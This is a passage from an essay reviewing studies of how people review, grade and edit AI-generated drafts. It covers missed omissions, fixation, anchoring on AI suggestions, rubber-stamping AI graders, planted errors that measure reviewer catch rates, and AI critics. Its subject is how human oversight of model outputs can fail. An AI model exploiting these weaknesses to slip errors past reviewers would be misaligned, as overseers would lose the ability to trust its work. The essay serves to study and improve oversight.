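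People may give a low figure for "all other problems" because they failed to think of the missing causes, because they trusted whoever drew the tree to include the important ones, or because unclear boundaries led them to file an ignition fault under "battery". *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested these explanations by varying the cover story's credibility and by studying separately how people came up with causes and how they sorted them. It concluded that the causes that come to mind are a biased selection, and that this is a broad threat to such estimates. Unclear categories added to the problem.

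This is evidence about judging because the students were assessing something already made, although they were estimating percentages, not looking for faults in an answer. In a follow-up experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the overall chance of a car failing to start was lower. Similarly, a reply that mentions few dangers might make the patient's whole situation look safer to the pharmacist.

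### Clinical drafts with something missing

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 studies of AI in clinical documentation, including software that drafts notes from the audio of consultations. Most of the errors were omissions. Reported rates suggest that drafts omit something relevant from 3.45% of the sentences in the transcript, while 1.47% of the sentences in the note are invented. About 17% of the omissions could have caused major harm, compared with 44% of the invented sentences.

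O'Kane and colleagues suggest that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. That fits the fault tree, but they give no separate detection rate for omissions. They also report that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, so reviewing can work very well. But a clinician who checks a note from her own consultation can compare it with what she remembers, while the pharmacist has no memory of a complete reply about warfarin to compare with the draft.

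Writing from scratch doesn't prevent omissions either. In direct comparisons, AI left out less than clinicians did but invented more. In a nursing study cited in the same review, half of the patient problems that staff discussed aloud were never recorded.

Patient messages at Stanford offer limited evidence about which omissions clinicians let through. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to look for errors in 1,570 drafted replies, with similar past exchanges for comparison. The model found 36 errors in the 132 drafts that clinicians had used (0.27 per draft) and 989 in the 1,438 they had discarded (0.69 per draft).

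Clinicians seem to have been better at avoiding some omissions than others. Incomplete answers to the patient's question were less common in the drafts they used, by 8 percentage points. Several subtler gaps were slightly more common, relative to other errors. Failing to send the patient for more urgent care was up by 1.1 points, missing advice on what to do if things got worse by 0.4, and overlooking another possible diagnosis by 0.3. The likely reason is that clinicians can check a draft against the patient's question on the screen, but have no list of warning signs there to check it against.

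These increases are too small to support a firm conclusion. The used drafts contained only 36 errors, so one or two cases could account for each increase. Such omissions can also make up a larger share of far fewer errors without becoming more common per draft. The model that labelled the errors was also unreliable. A physician independently checked 100 of the drafts. The model found 58% of the errors the physician found, and only 44% of the errors it reported matched the physician's.

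Clinicians also chose which drafts to use, so the lower error rate doesn't show that reviewing removed errors. They may have picked the better drafts, or the model may have drafted better replies to easy questions, and clinicians may have been more willing to use those. Chen and colleagues counted errors in the drafts, not in the replies that patients received, and some clinicians may have added the missing advice before sending.

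### The missing baking powder

A closer comparison of writing and reviewing comes from audio description, the spoken narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026) asked 30 beginners to describe five videos of about two minutes each, one from scratch and four by editing AI drafts. Two of the drafts were weak, made with little more than the prompt "describe the scene", and two were better, made with professional guidelines and information about the video.

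A recipe video prominently displayed the instruction "1/2 tsp baking powder", which both drafts left out. Of the 16 people who described this video from scratch, 14 included the instruction. Five of the eight who edited the better draft added it, but only one of the six who edited the weaker draft did.

Editors therefore supplied the instruction 43% of the time and writers 88%. A gap that wide would arise by chance only about once in 50 such comparisons. But Do and colleagues chose the instruction as an illustration, and it is only one line in one video. Taken alone, the result for the better draft could easily be due to chance.

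The weaker draft may have done more damage because it needed so much other work. On average, editors deleted 11 passages per session from weaker drafts and only one from better drafts. People busy removing repetition have less attention for what is missing. Even so, three of the six people with the weaker recipe draft added another missing instruction, to use half a tablespoon of oil.

Across 55 sessions with the better drafts, people inserted only three passages with information the draft lacked, although they also added details while rewording. The drafts may have been nearly complete, or people may have stopped looking. They did miss some mistakes. One draft had an instruction to turn a sheet of paper 45 degrees when the video showed a turn of 90, and only one of 13 editors corrected it.

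The participants disagreed about whether drafts helped them see. Eight said that a draft drew their attention to things they might have missed, while another preferred to work without one to avoid "bias for observation". Both could be right. A draft reminds people of what it contains, and on a difficult video about neurons it gave beginners descriptions they would have struggled to write. (Nobody described the difficult videos from scratch, so we can't tell how much the drafts helped there.)

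### What people recognise but don't think of

People also leave out a lot when they have nothing to prompt them. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to list everything that mattered to them in an important decision. The students then saw a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked those that mattered to them, and marked which of these they had already listed. In two experiments the decision was which business school to attend, and in the third it was which summer internship to take.

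| Decision | People | Objectives ticked | Already on their own list | Recognised only on the master list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business school | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Business school, top ten ranked a week later | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The students knew these decisions well. Those in the first two experiments had already chosen a school, while those in the third were looking for internships and had a week to think about their answers, with a reminder partway through. They still missed more than half of what they later said mattered.

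The missing objectives mattered to the students. The internship students rated the objectives they had thought of at 7.4 out of 9 for importance and the ones they had only recognised at 6.8. In the second experiment, 35% of the students did not list the objective they later ranked first.

Bond and colleagues checked whether the students were rating everything highly, since ticking a box is easy and people given a long list will probably agree with anything that sounds sensible. They added an invented objective, mentoring other employees, to the internship ratings, and it scored only 2.9, so the students weren't rating everything highly. The students also matched their own objectives to the master list generously. One matched "provides an enjoyable environment" to making good networking contacts. Stricter matching would have made their own lists look even less complete.

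So reading a good reply could remind the pharmacist of much that she would have left out. But the master lists were much broader than any one person's answer. The researchers built them by brainstorming and talking to former students, and the internship list also drew on the participants' own answers. Two candidate replies from one model, by contrast, may well share the same gaps.

Examples aren't always the best reminder, either. *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) found that sample objectives helped people less than category names did. Challenging people to do better also worked well if they were warned that important objectives were missing. The students with the fault tree were also warned, but only that the branches "probably" didn't cover everything, and nobody asked them to name what was missing.

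People can also discover what they want by grading. In 2024, Shreya Shankar and colleagues described this as "criteria drift" among people setting criteria for a language model's outputs. These people needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out some criteria only by seeing outputs. Likewise, a pharmacist writing a rubric might not think to forbid false reassurance until she read a reply that began "Don't worry".

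Grading has a real advantage over writing, because a person who only writes replies may never see the strange ways a model can go wrong. Seeing a single bizarre fault can lead a grader to think of a new criterion. This probably works less well for omissions, because a grader may read a hundred replies that all lack the same warning without noticing that it is missing.

A draft can therefore make the final answer more complete even if it makes the reviewer less observant. Suppose a full reply about warfarin has ten points. Working alone, the pharmacist thinks of each point 60% of the time, so her replies contain six on average. A draft supplies seven of the points and makes her less likely to think of the other three, say 40% of the time. The edited reply contains

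7 + 3 × 0.4 = 8.2 points

The patient gets a fuller answer, although the pharmacist notices less. With these percentages, editing produces the more complete reply whenever the draft covers more than a third of the points.

If the model always leaves out the same three points, 1,000 edited replies will contain about 400 examples of each, compared with 600 in 1,000 replies the pharmacist wrote alone. If she only chose between drafts, there would be none. A clinic that wants good replies today could sensibly prefer editing, while a developer who wants to teach the model what it lacks has more reason to pay for writing. The fall from 60% to 40% is invented, but it is smaller than the fall in the baking powder example.

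### Fixation on an answer already seen

Someone who notices a gap in a draft may still keep its way of describing things. One person editing a draft for a clip from the animated film *Tangled* added a missing action: "The woman is hiding behind the clothes hanger." The woman is Rapunzel, the main character, but the editor kept the draft's term, "the woman."

Fixation is difficulty thinking of alternatives after seeing an example. The psychologist Steven Smith and colleagues demonstrated it in 1993 with tasks such as inventing imaginary creatures. People who saw examples first tended to give their own creatures features from those examples.

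De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, explain fixation as a problem of memory. When people search for an idea, what they have just read comes to mind first and blocks what they would otherwise have remembered. In a related effect called part-list cuing, seeing some items from a list makes the others harder to recall. Seeing the battery and the fuel system in the fault tree may likewise have made it harder for students to think of the ignition.

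Telling people to think more broadly may not help. De Freitas and colleagues cite an experiment in which a prompt to revise ideas to be bolder and more distinct made a language model's ideas more varied but had almost no effect on people's. Examples do have benefits, however. Average quality is higher in design contests where entrants can see the leading entries, although originality is lower.

Research on AI has found a similar mixture. In 2024, Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues found that people who used AI-generated images while developing design ideas became more fixated and explored fewer directions. That year, Doshi and Hauser found that AI ideas helped people write more creative short stories but made the stories more alike. If 100 pharmacists read the same draft before writing demonstrations, each demonstration might improve while the collection became less varied. Similarly, the Boston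 oncologists' replies agreed far more about clinical content once they all worked from GPT-4's drafts.

These experiments tested what people came up with after seeing an example, and nobody in them graded an answer. A grader can see that one reply is worse than another without having an original idea, and patients rarely need an original reply about warfarin. Fixation would matter more if every candidate reply took the wrong approach, such as giving written advice when somebody should phone the patient at once.

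Exposure to AI output doesn't always narrow people's ideas. *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which seeing AI examples made a group's ideas more diverse. It also cites one in which writers who consulted a model before thinking for themselves converged on its suggestions, while those who consulted it afterwards didn't.

### Choosing among ideas from AI

In their own experiment, Huang and colleagues had people both think of ideas and choose among them. They asked 148 teams of three students to each invent a product, such as a combination of a backpack and a pet accessory. Teams had 15 minutes to search for ideas, 15 to select and develop the best, and 10 for a final review. Some teams had an AI assistant only during the search, some only during selection, some throughout and some never.

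| When the team had AI | Ideas written down before selection | Expert rating of the final proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3.9 | 4.39 |
| During the search | 19.8 | 4.88 |
| During selection | About 4 | 4.52 |

Four experts gave the ratings without knowing which teams had used AI, and originality counted for most of each rating. Teams with AI during the search wrote down fewer ideas of their own, an average of 1.3 compared with 3.9 for teams without it, though they may have had others they didn't record. Their final proposals were still better, because the assistant gave them many more ideas to choose from. As with the ten points about warfarin, the AI added more value than was lost when people contributed less. The ratings don't show whether different teams' products became more alike, the drawback that Doshi and Hauser found.

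Thinking without AI for fifteen minutes didn't make teams keep their own ideas. When they got the assistant for the selection stage, many began searching for ideas again. Only 5% of the text they eventually submitted dated from before selection, compared with 22% for teams without AI. They also submitted 73% more proposals, but the experts didn't rate those proposals clearly higher.

Huang and colleagues argue that ideas arriving after the main comparison get into the final work without having to compete. That is plausible, but timing wasn't the only difference. The assistant had instructions to produce ideas during the search and to refine them during selection. Teams also knew the number of proposals would count a little towards their score, which gave them a reason to keep adding more. Choosing which of your own team's ideas to develop is also quite different from grading a stranger's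 finished answer.

Chen and Jiao (2026), in *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, tested judging alone. Fifty people looked at sets of eight posters and picked the one they liked most. The posters ranged in style from sparse to crowded, and the researchers counted how often people picked either of two designs from the middle of that range, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. It happened 56% of the time when the set covered the whole range and 34% when all eight posters looked similar.

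Chen and Jiao conclude that greater variety makes people more likely to choose a central design. But the sets of similar posters contained four central designs, and the count included only two of them. If people liked all four equally, they picked a central design about 68% of the time in those sets. The 56% is still well above chance, but people may just like moderately busy posters. To rule that out, researchers would have to show the same poster in the middle of one set and at the edge of another.

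The posters were also handmade, despite the paper's title. A person can take in eight posters at a glance but has to read replies one by one. De Freitas and colleagues argue more broadly that evaluators mark down original ideas, partly because such ideas seem uncertain and partly because people compare them with familiar ones. They expect this to get worse as evaluators face more ideas, but they offer a framework and not an experiment of their own.

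If graders do prefer replies that resemble the others in a set, showing them more varied candidates would help less with missing content than it seemed. Suppose only one of eight replies lists the warning signs, and it also looks unlike the rest. Graders might reject it because it differs from the other seven, on top of any general preference for typical text.

### What a test on preference raters would need

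None of these experiments used people who compare answers to train a language model. A direct test would randomly assign such graders to different tasks, with the same training and time per question. Some would write an answer from the question alone. Others would rate or edit a single answer, or choose between two. Another group would grade in the same way but also say what was missing, because being asked to do so might itself make people look for omissions.

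Before anyone wrote or graded, experts would have to agree on what each reply should contain without seeing the candidates, because their list might otherwise share the candidates' gaps. The researchers would then remove some points from one candidate and others from both. The grader has to think of the warning signs herself only when both candidates lack them, since otherwise she can read them in at least one.

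At the end, everyone would see the experts' list and mark the points they agreed belonged in the reply, as the students did for Bond and colleagues. A pharmacist might fail to mention black stools because she doesn't know they are a warning sign. If she does know but didn't think of it after reading candidate B, and writers with the same knowledge did, then reading B may have narrowed what she noticed. The researchers would also have to count unnecessary additions, since a grader could catch every omission by demanding that each reply mention everything.

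To test imagination, the researchers could ask each person for a second reply that took a different approach but would still serve the patient. Judges who didn't know how the person had worked would decide whether the approach was really different and whether it was good. The researchers could then have some people only grade and others only write for several weeks, and repeat the test with new questions. This would show whether any narrowing lasts beyond the answer that caused it.

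The test would need to be much larger than the baking powder comparison, which had 16 writers and 14 editors. If writers included a given point 60% of the time and graders noticed its absence 45% of the time, researchers would need about 170 independent judgments in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more in practice, because a person who overlooks one omission is probably more likely to overlook the next.

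## Ways to keep the reviewer's judgment independent

The most direct protection is to have the pharmacist commit to an answer before she sees the model's draft, so that the draft can't influence it. She reads the question about the spreading bruise, writes "today", and only then sees the model's "within the week". If she then settles on "in the next two days", the record at least shows what she thought before seeing the draft.

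### Answering before seeing the model's answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this arrangement and two milder ones on 199 people choosing healthier meals. Participants looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate to replace. A simulated AI suggested answers, a quarter of which the researchers had made wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately, while others had to choose an answer, click a button, or wait 30 seconds before seeing it.

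| Arrangement | Right on all questions | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Choose first, click or wait | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The delays more than tripled how often people answered correctly when the AI was wrong, without lowering overall accuracy. But people with no AI got 49% of those questions right, so the delays recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions. The three kinds of delay had similar results, so the experiment doesn't show that choosing first works better than waiting 30 seconds.

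Experts seem to gain less from answering before they see the AI's output. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's flags from the start, and eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis. The first group reported 71% of the findings the AI had flagged, and the second group reported 65%. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so answering first didn't take noticeably longer.

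It didn't make the radiologists more accurate either. They were right on 90% of findings when they answered first, 91% when they saw the flags at once, and the AI alone was right on 94%. Those who had answered first resisted the AI when it was right as well as when it was wrong. They changed their diagnosis in only about 5% of the cases where the AI disagreed, so their own first answers may have become the anchor. (The groups were too small to reveal a modest difference in accuracy.)

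A randomised trial with 70 American doctors had a similar result. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), doctors who consulted a customised GPT-4 from the start of each written case scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after consulting it. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, but the doctors who saw the AI first did about nine points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. They took 631 seconds per case, compared with 688 for the other group. GPT-4 alone scored slightly higher than either group, so doctors stood to gain, on average, by following it.

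The trial also showed that a person's answer can influence the model's. Doctors in the group that answered first pasted their answers into the chat with the case, and GPT-4 leaned towards those answers despite instructions to analyse the case independently. Its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases where the chat contained them, and in 3% of comparable cases where it didn't. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports the same kind of influence, sometimes helpful and sometimes harmful, in models from five developers. The pharmacist's "today" should therefore stay hidden from the model until it has written its own answer.

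Having reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer weakens its influence on them, which improves the final answer only where the reviewer is the better judge. The first answers are still useful to developers, even if reviewers later abandon them. They record what people think without the model, and cases where the two disagree are a good place to look for errors by either. The drawback is that people still have to do the work of answering, which developers hoped to avoid by switching to grading.

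### Test sets that people label independently

Developers can limit that cost by collecting independent answers for only a sample of questions. They keep the sample out of training and use it to test the model or an AI grader. This avoids the inflated scores that come from testing against labels people made by correcting the model's output.

In *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, Dietz contrasts this with a more common arrangement, in which an AI grader scores each output and a person corrects the scores they disagree with. Dietz calls the likely result rubber-stamping, because people who see the AI's score first tend to confirm it, especially under time pressure. Developers often give the corrections back to the AI grader as examples, so it learns from judgments it has already influenced.

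Dietz accepts that grading first removes this anchor, but argues that it leaves the grader without support. A pharmacist who sums up a long reply in one number must weigh many things at once, and nobody can tell afterwards which of them lowered the score. Two pharmacists may interpret the instructions differently or overlook different facts, and their criteria may drift as they see more replies.

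A test set also has to be fairly large. If a model is right 80% of the time, 100 independent labels measure its accuracy to within about eight percentage points, and 400 to within about four. A set of 100 could therefore miss a distortion as large as the parser Turbo's gain of nearly seven points.

Dietz, who develops methods of this kind, prefers a solution that works much like a rubric. Experts list the information each answer must contain, and an AI searches the outputs for it. The pharmacist supplies the part that is hardest to think of after reading a draft, and doesn't have to keep reading near-identical replies.

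Her list will still have gaps, since the business students listed fewer than half of the objectives they later said mattered. She could write a first version from the question alone, then read several replies and add what they remind her of, marking the additions. That would give her an independent first version and a more complete second one. In the trials of answering first, people gave diagnoses and choices, not lists, so the trials don't show how well this would work.

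### A few well-chosen items at the start

Graders can also anchor on the items they have just graded. A pharmacist who starts with three very bad replies may be too generous to the fourth. In their 2024 conference paper *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process*, Toker, Sarne and Schler tried to prevent this with a calibration batch. People label these few items before the real work starts, and the researchers then discard them.

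People rated how positive 15 food reviews were on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers took the average rating from a large group as the truth and subtracted the error that even a perfect rater would make by having to choose a whole number. The remaining error averaged 0.58 points without calibration, 0.54 after calibration with three random reviews and 0.47 after calibration with three chosen ones. The first chosen review was neither very positive nor very negative, the second was very negative and the third was near the middle. The same rules for choosing reviews reduced the error for hotel reviews from 0.21 to 0.16.

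Three extra items for every 15 add 20% to the work, though the share falls in longer batches. The benefit probably falls too, because uncalibrated raters became more accurate as they went along. The rules for choosing the extra items came from a model that predicted high or low error correctly only 61% of the time, so better sets of items may exist. A calibration batch also moves people towards the average opinion, which suits a question about how positive a review sounds. It wouldn't correct a mistaken belief that most pharmacists share, and it doesn't reduce the influence of a model's draft on the reviewer.

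### Planted errors

None of these arrangements measures how many errors a reviewer lets through. A developer can measure this undercorrection by planting known errors among the replies, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands. The share of planted errors the reviewer catches also gives a rough estimate of how many errors the model made itself. If the pharmacist catches 60% of the planted errors and correctly rejects 30 of the model's own wrong replies, the model probably wrote about 50 wrong replies, of which she missed about 20.

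This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Toker and colleagues removed careless workers by including two reviews so extreme that anyone paying attention would score them correctly. A reply recommending ten times the usual dose would also test attention, but would show little about whether the pharmacist notices that "within the week" is too slow. Developers should therefore plant copies of the mistakes their current model makes, and replace them as the model changes.

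The estimate is also imprecise. Twelve catches out of 20 are consistent with a true rate from about 36% to 81%, and 60 out of 100 narrow that to roughly 50–70%. Planting more errors makes the estimate more precise but the work less realistic, because people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. That may be welcome if the aim is to keep reviewers alert, but the measured rate will then overstate how well they do on ordinary days. Someone must also make sure no planted reply reaches a patient.

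A comparison group that answers without a draft, like the people without AI in the meal experiment, would show how many of the misses the draft caused.

### Easier comparison questions

Some wrong grades come from questions that are too hard to answer reliably. *Comparing Comparisons*, a workshop paper on training from human preferences, proposes showing the grader two pairs at once and asking which pair is easier to compare. The grader then picks the better item in that pair. A pair is usually easier to compare when one item is much better, so the first answer gives some information about strength of preference, which ordinary choices leave out.

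For example, one pair might contain a dangerous reply about warfarin and a safe one, while the other contains two safe replies with different wording. The pharmacist would choose the first pair and then the safe reply. The developer learns, without asking her for a score, that the gap between replies is probably larger in the first pair. According to the paper, this should reduce mental effort, and the method learned efficiently on standard benchmarks. Those benchmarks use recorded sequences of actions, such as a simulated robot's movements, which are quicker to take in than four medical replies.

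Letting graders avoid hard comparisons could also leave a developer without the judgments it needs most. If the second pair differed only in how urgently each reply treated a bruise, the pharmacist might skip it every time. The developer could send the skipped pairs to a specialist with more time, but that would reduce the saving.

### Clearer formatting and visible alternatives

Reviewers may miss a questionable decision because it is deep in a paragraph, or because they can't think of another way to do the task. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested remedies for both problems. Marketing and sales professionals looked for flaws in an AI's analysis of sales data by reading a plain-language account of what it had done. They knew that the AI often made mistakes, and the best performers earned a bonus.

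Ten people read ordinary paragraphs. Another 18 read versions divided into clear steps, and half of those versions also gave two alternatives for each step. In one task, the AI was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000.

| Version | People who noticed that the AI tested only one price |
|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraphs | 5 of 10 |
| Clear steps | 8 of 9 |
| Clear steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

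This was the only flaw that clear steps made much easier to find. The alternatives seem to have distracted people from it, but a difference this large (8 of 9 against 4 of 9) would arise by chance about one time in eight. People who saw alternatives found the most flaws in tasks 1, 3, 5 and 7, while those who saw only clear steps found more in tasks 2, 4 and 8.

Virk and Liu suggest that the alternatives in the second group of tasks were too technical. In the first group, the flaws people found had little to do with the alternatives they were shown, so reading the alternatives may have helped by making them think harder. If so, alternatives need to be simple enough for the reader to follow. For the warfarin reply, "see a doctor today" would be a more useful alternative than a different method of estimating bleeding risk.

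Giving reviewers arguments for both sides is another way to show them alternatives. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 people answer difficult two-choice questions with help from a language model whose own answers were right 75% of the time. Everyone guessed first. Half then read the model's case for each answer before questioning the model, and the other half questioned it right away.

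People who read both cases were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, but the preregistered analysis found no clear benefit. Reading both cases did reduce the model's influence. Someone who started undecided would typically have ended about 74% confident in the model's answer after reading both cases, and 83% without them. In an exploratory analysis, people who read both cases also did better when the model was wrong. However, their stated probabilities were slightly less accurate overall, so some of their resistance to the model's answers was probably misplaced.

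### AI critics and other assistance

A reviewer who lacks the knowledge to find an error won't find it by answering first, but an AI critic might point it out. An early example was OpenAI's CriticGPT (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). People inserted bugs into code, and both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of them than OpenAI's contractors did, although the contractors typically spent 50 minutes on a task. The contractors wrote shorter reviews and sometimes didn't know the subject well enough. But a team of contractors and CriticGPT didn't outperform CriticGPT alone, according to *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025).

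Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, gave people only the work they were likely to do better than the AI. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini models was accurate. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority vote of several people on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Letting people decide those 280 and the AI decide the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%.

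The team then tried different kinds of help on the uncertain sentences. The fullest version showed the AI's search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence. It helped people when the AI was right but misled them when the AI was wrong. Showing only the search results and quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right, and did no measurable harm when the AI was wrong. With this help, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy.

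Practice may explain part of that last gain, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, seeing the evidence no longer helped more experienced raters, and the version with verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. Assistance that helps a new pharmacist could therefore hinder them within months, so a developer would have to keep testing it.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, is less encouraging. It collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including possible lies by models and unsafe plans for agents. One kind of help showed up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. The other used Gemini to split the task into smaller questions and answer the ones it was confident about. The accuracy figures are for the most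 common answer among three people.

| Kind of help | All items | Items the model got wrong, without help | Items the model got wrong, with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | | |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 64.5% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. Showing people several candidate answers didn't prevent this. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another on the list was right, people choosing from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on one set of items and 16% on another. On one factual dataset, Gemini had answered 96% of the smaller questions, so people were mostly reviewing its answers again. Shi and colleagues compared groups but did not treat the differences as proof of cause, and the assistants lacked the web search that the models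 had on some of the tests.

People could still have contributed a lot. On 12.7% of all items, people working without help were right and Sonnet was wrong, so a perfect way of choosing between them would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. The 260 combinations of data, confidence measure and method that the team tried averaged 0.3 points worse than using the better of the two sources alone. A model's low confidence was a useful signal for Google's fact-checker, but evidently it isn't useful everywhere.

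### How help becomes a second anchor

Suppose a critic comments that the draft saying "within the week" is too long and should name the drug. The pharmacist makes both changes and sends the draft. Both comments are correct, but the lack of any comment about the bruise reassures her, much as the lack of an alert from prescribing software seems to have reassured the medical students.

The pharmacist may catch more errors in total even as she finds fewer herself. Suppose ten of 100 drafts are wrong and she would catch five of them alone. A critic points out six, and she confirms them all. If she checks the other drafts as carefully as before, she catches half of the remaining four, for a total of eight. If she checks less carefully because of the critic and catches only a fifth of what it misses, the total is 6.8. If she is equally lax with a weaker critic that points out only three errors,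 the total is 4.4, fewer than she would catch alone.

A critic from another company isn't necessarily more independent. In Shi and colleagues' data, the errors of Sonnet and Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and a model's. A second model may therefore overlook the same thing as the first, in which case its agreement would reassure the pharmacist without adding much evidence.

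The timing and content of the help both matter. The reviewer could give her own verdict before seeing the critic's comments, and the critic could quote a drug reference instead of declaring the draft safe. But even evidence can mislead if the model chooses it badly. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

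### An illustration with 100 expert hours

The following division of 100 hours is an illustration that no trial has tested. Suppose five pharmacists help a developer improve and test a model that answers questions about medicines. Writing a reply and listing its essential points takes about ten minutes, which is a guess. Grading or reviewing a reply takes four minutes, so a pharmacist can do 15 an hour. Jain and colleagues' raters checked 13 to 25 items an hour, but each item was a single sentence.

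| Work | Hours | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Writing from the question alone | 40 | 240 replies, each with a list of essential points |
| Calibration | 1 | 3 practice grades from each pharmacist |
| Blind grading | 29 | 435 grades |
| Assisted review | 30 | 450 checked drafts, 45 of them with planted errors |

The pharmacists write their replies before comparing drafts, so that the drafts can't shape their lists, and they use different questions for each job. If all 240 writing questions call for the warning signs of bleeding, then at the rates used earlier, 144 of the replies would include them. Spending the same 40 hours on 600 comparisons would produce only about 24 pairs in which one draft includes the signs and the other doesn't.

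In the blind grading, the pharmacists see each reply without a machine score or a critic's comments. They grade 360 replies once, and a second pharmacist regrades 75 of them to measure how much the experts agree. If the model is right about 80% of the time, the 360 grades estimate its accuracy to within roughly four points, though that margin does not account for mistakes the pharmacists share.

During assisted review, each pharmacist records a verdict before seeing quoted evidence or comments from a critic. Suppose the pharmacists catch 27 of the 45 planted errors, or 60%. If 10% of the other 405 drafts are wrong, at that rate they would catch about 24 of those errors and miss about 16. But with only 45 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from about 44% to 74%.

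The best way to divide the hours depends heavily on the assumptions. If writing takes 20 minutes, the 40 hours produce only 120 replies. If the model already covers nearly everything on the pharmacists' lists, moving 20 of those hours to blind grading would narrow the test's margin from about four points to three. A clinic that sends the drafts to patients and has no model to train would have reason to move most of the writing hours to review.
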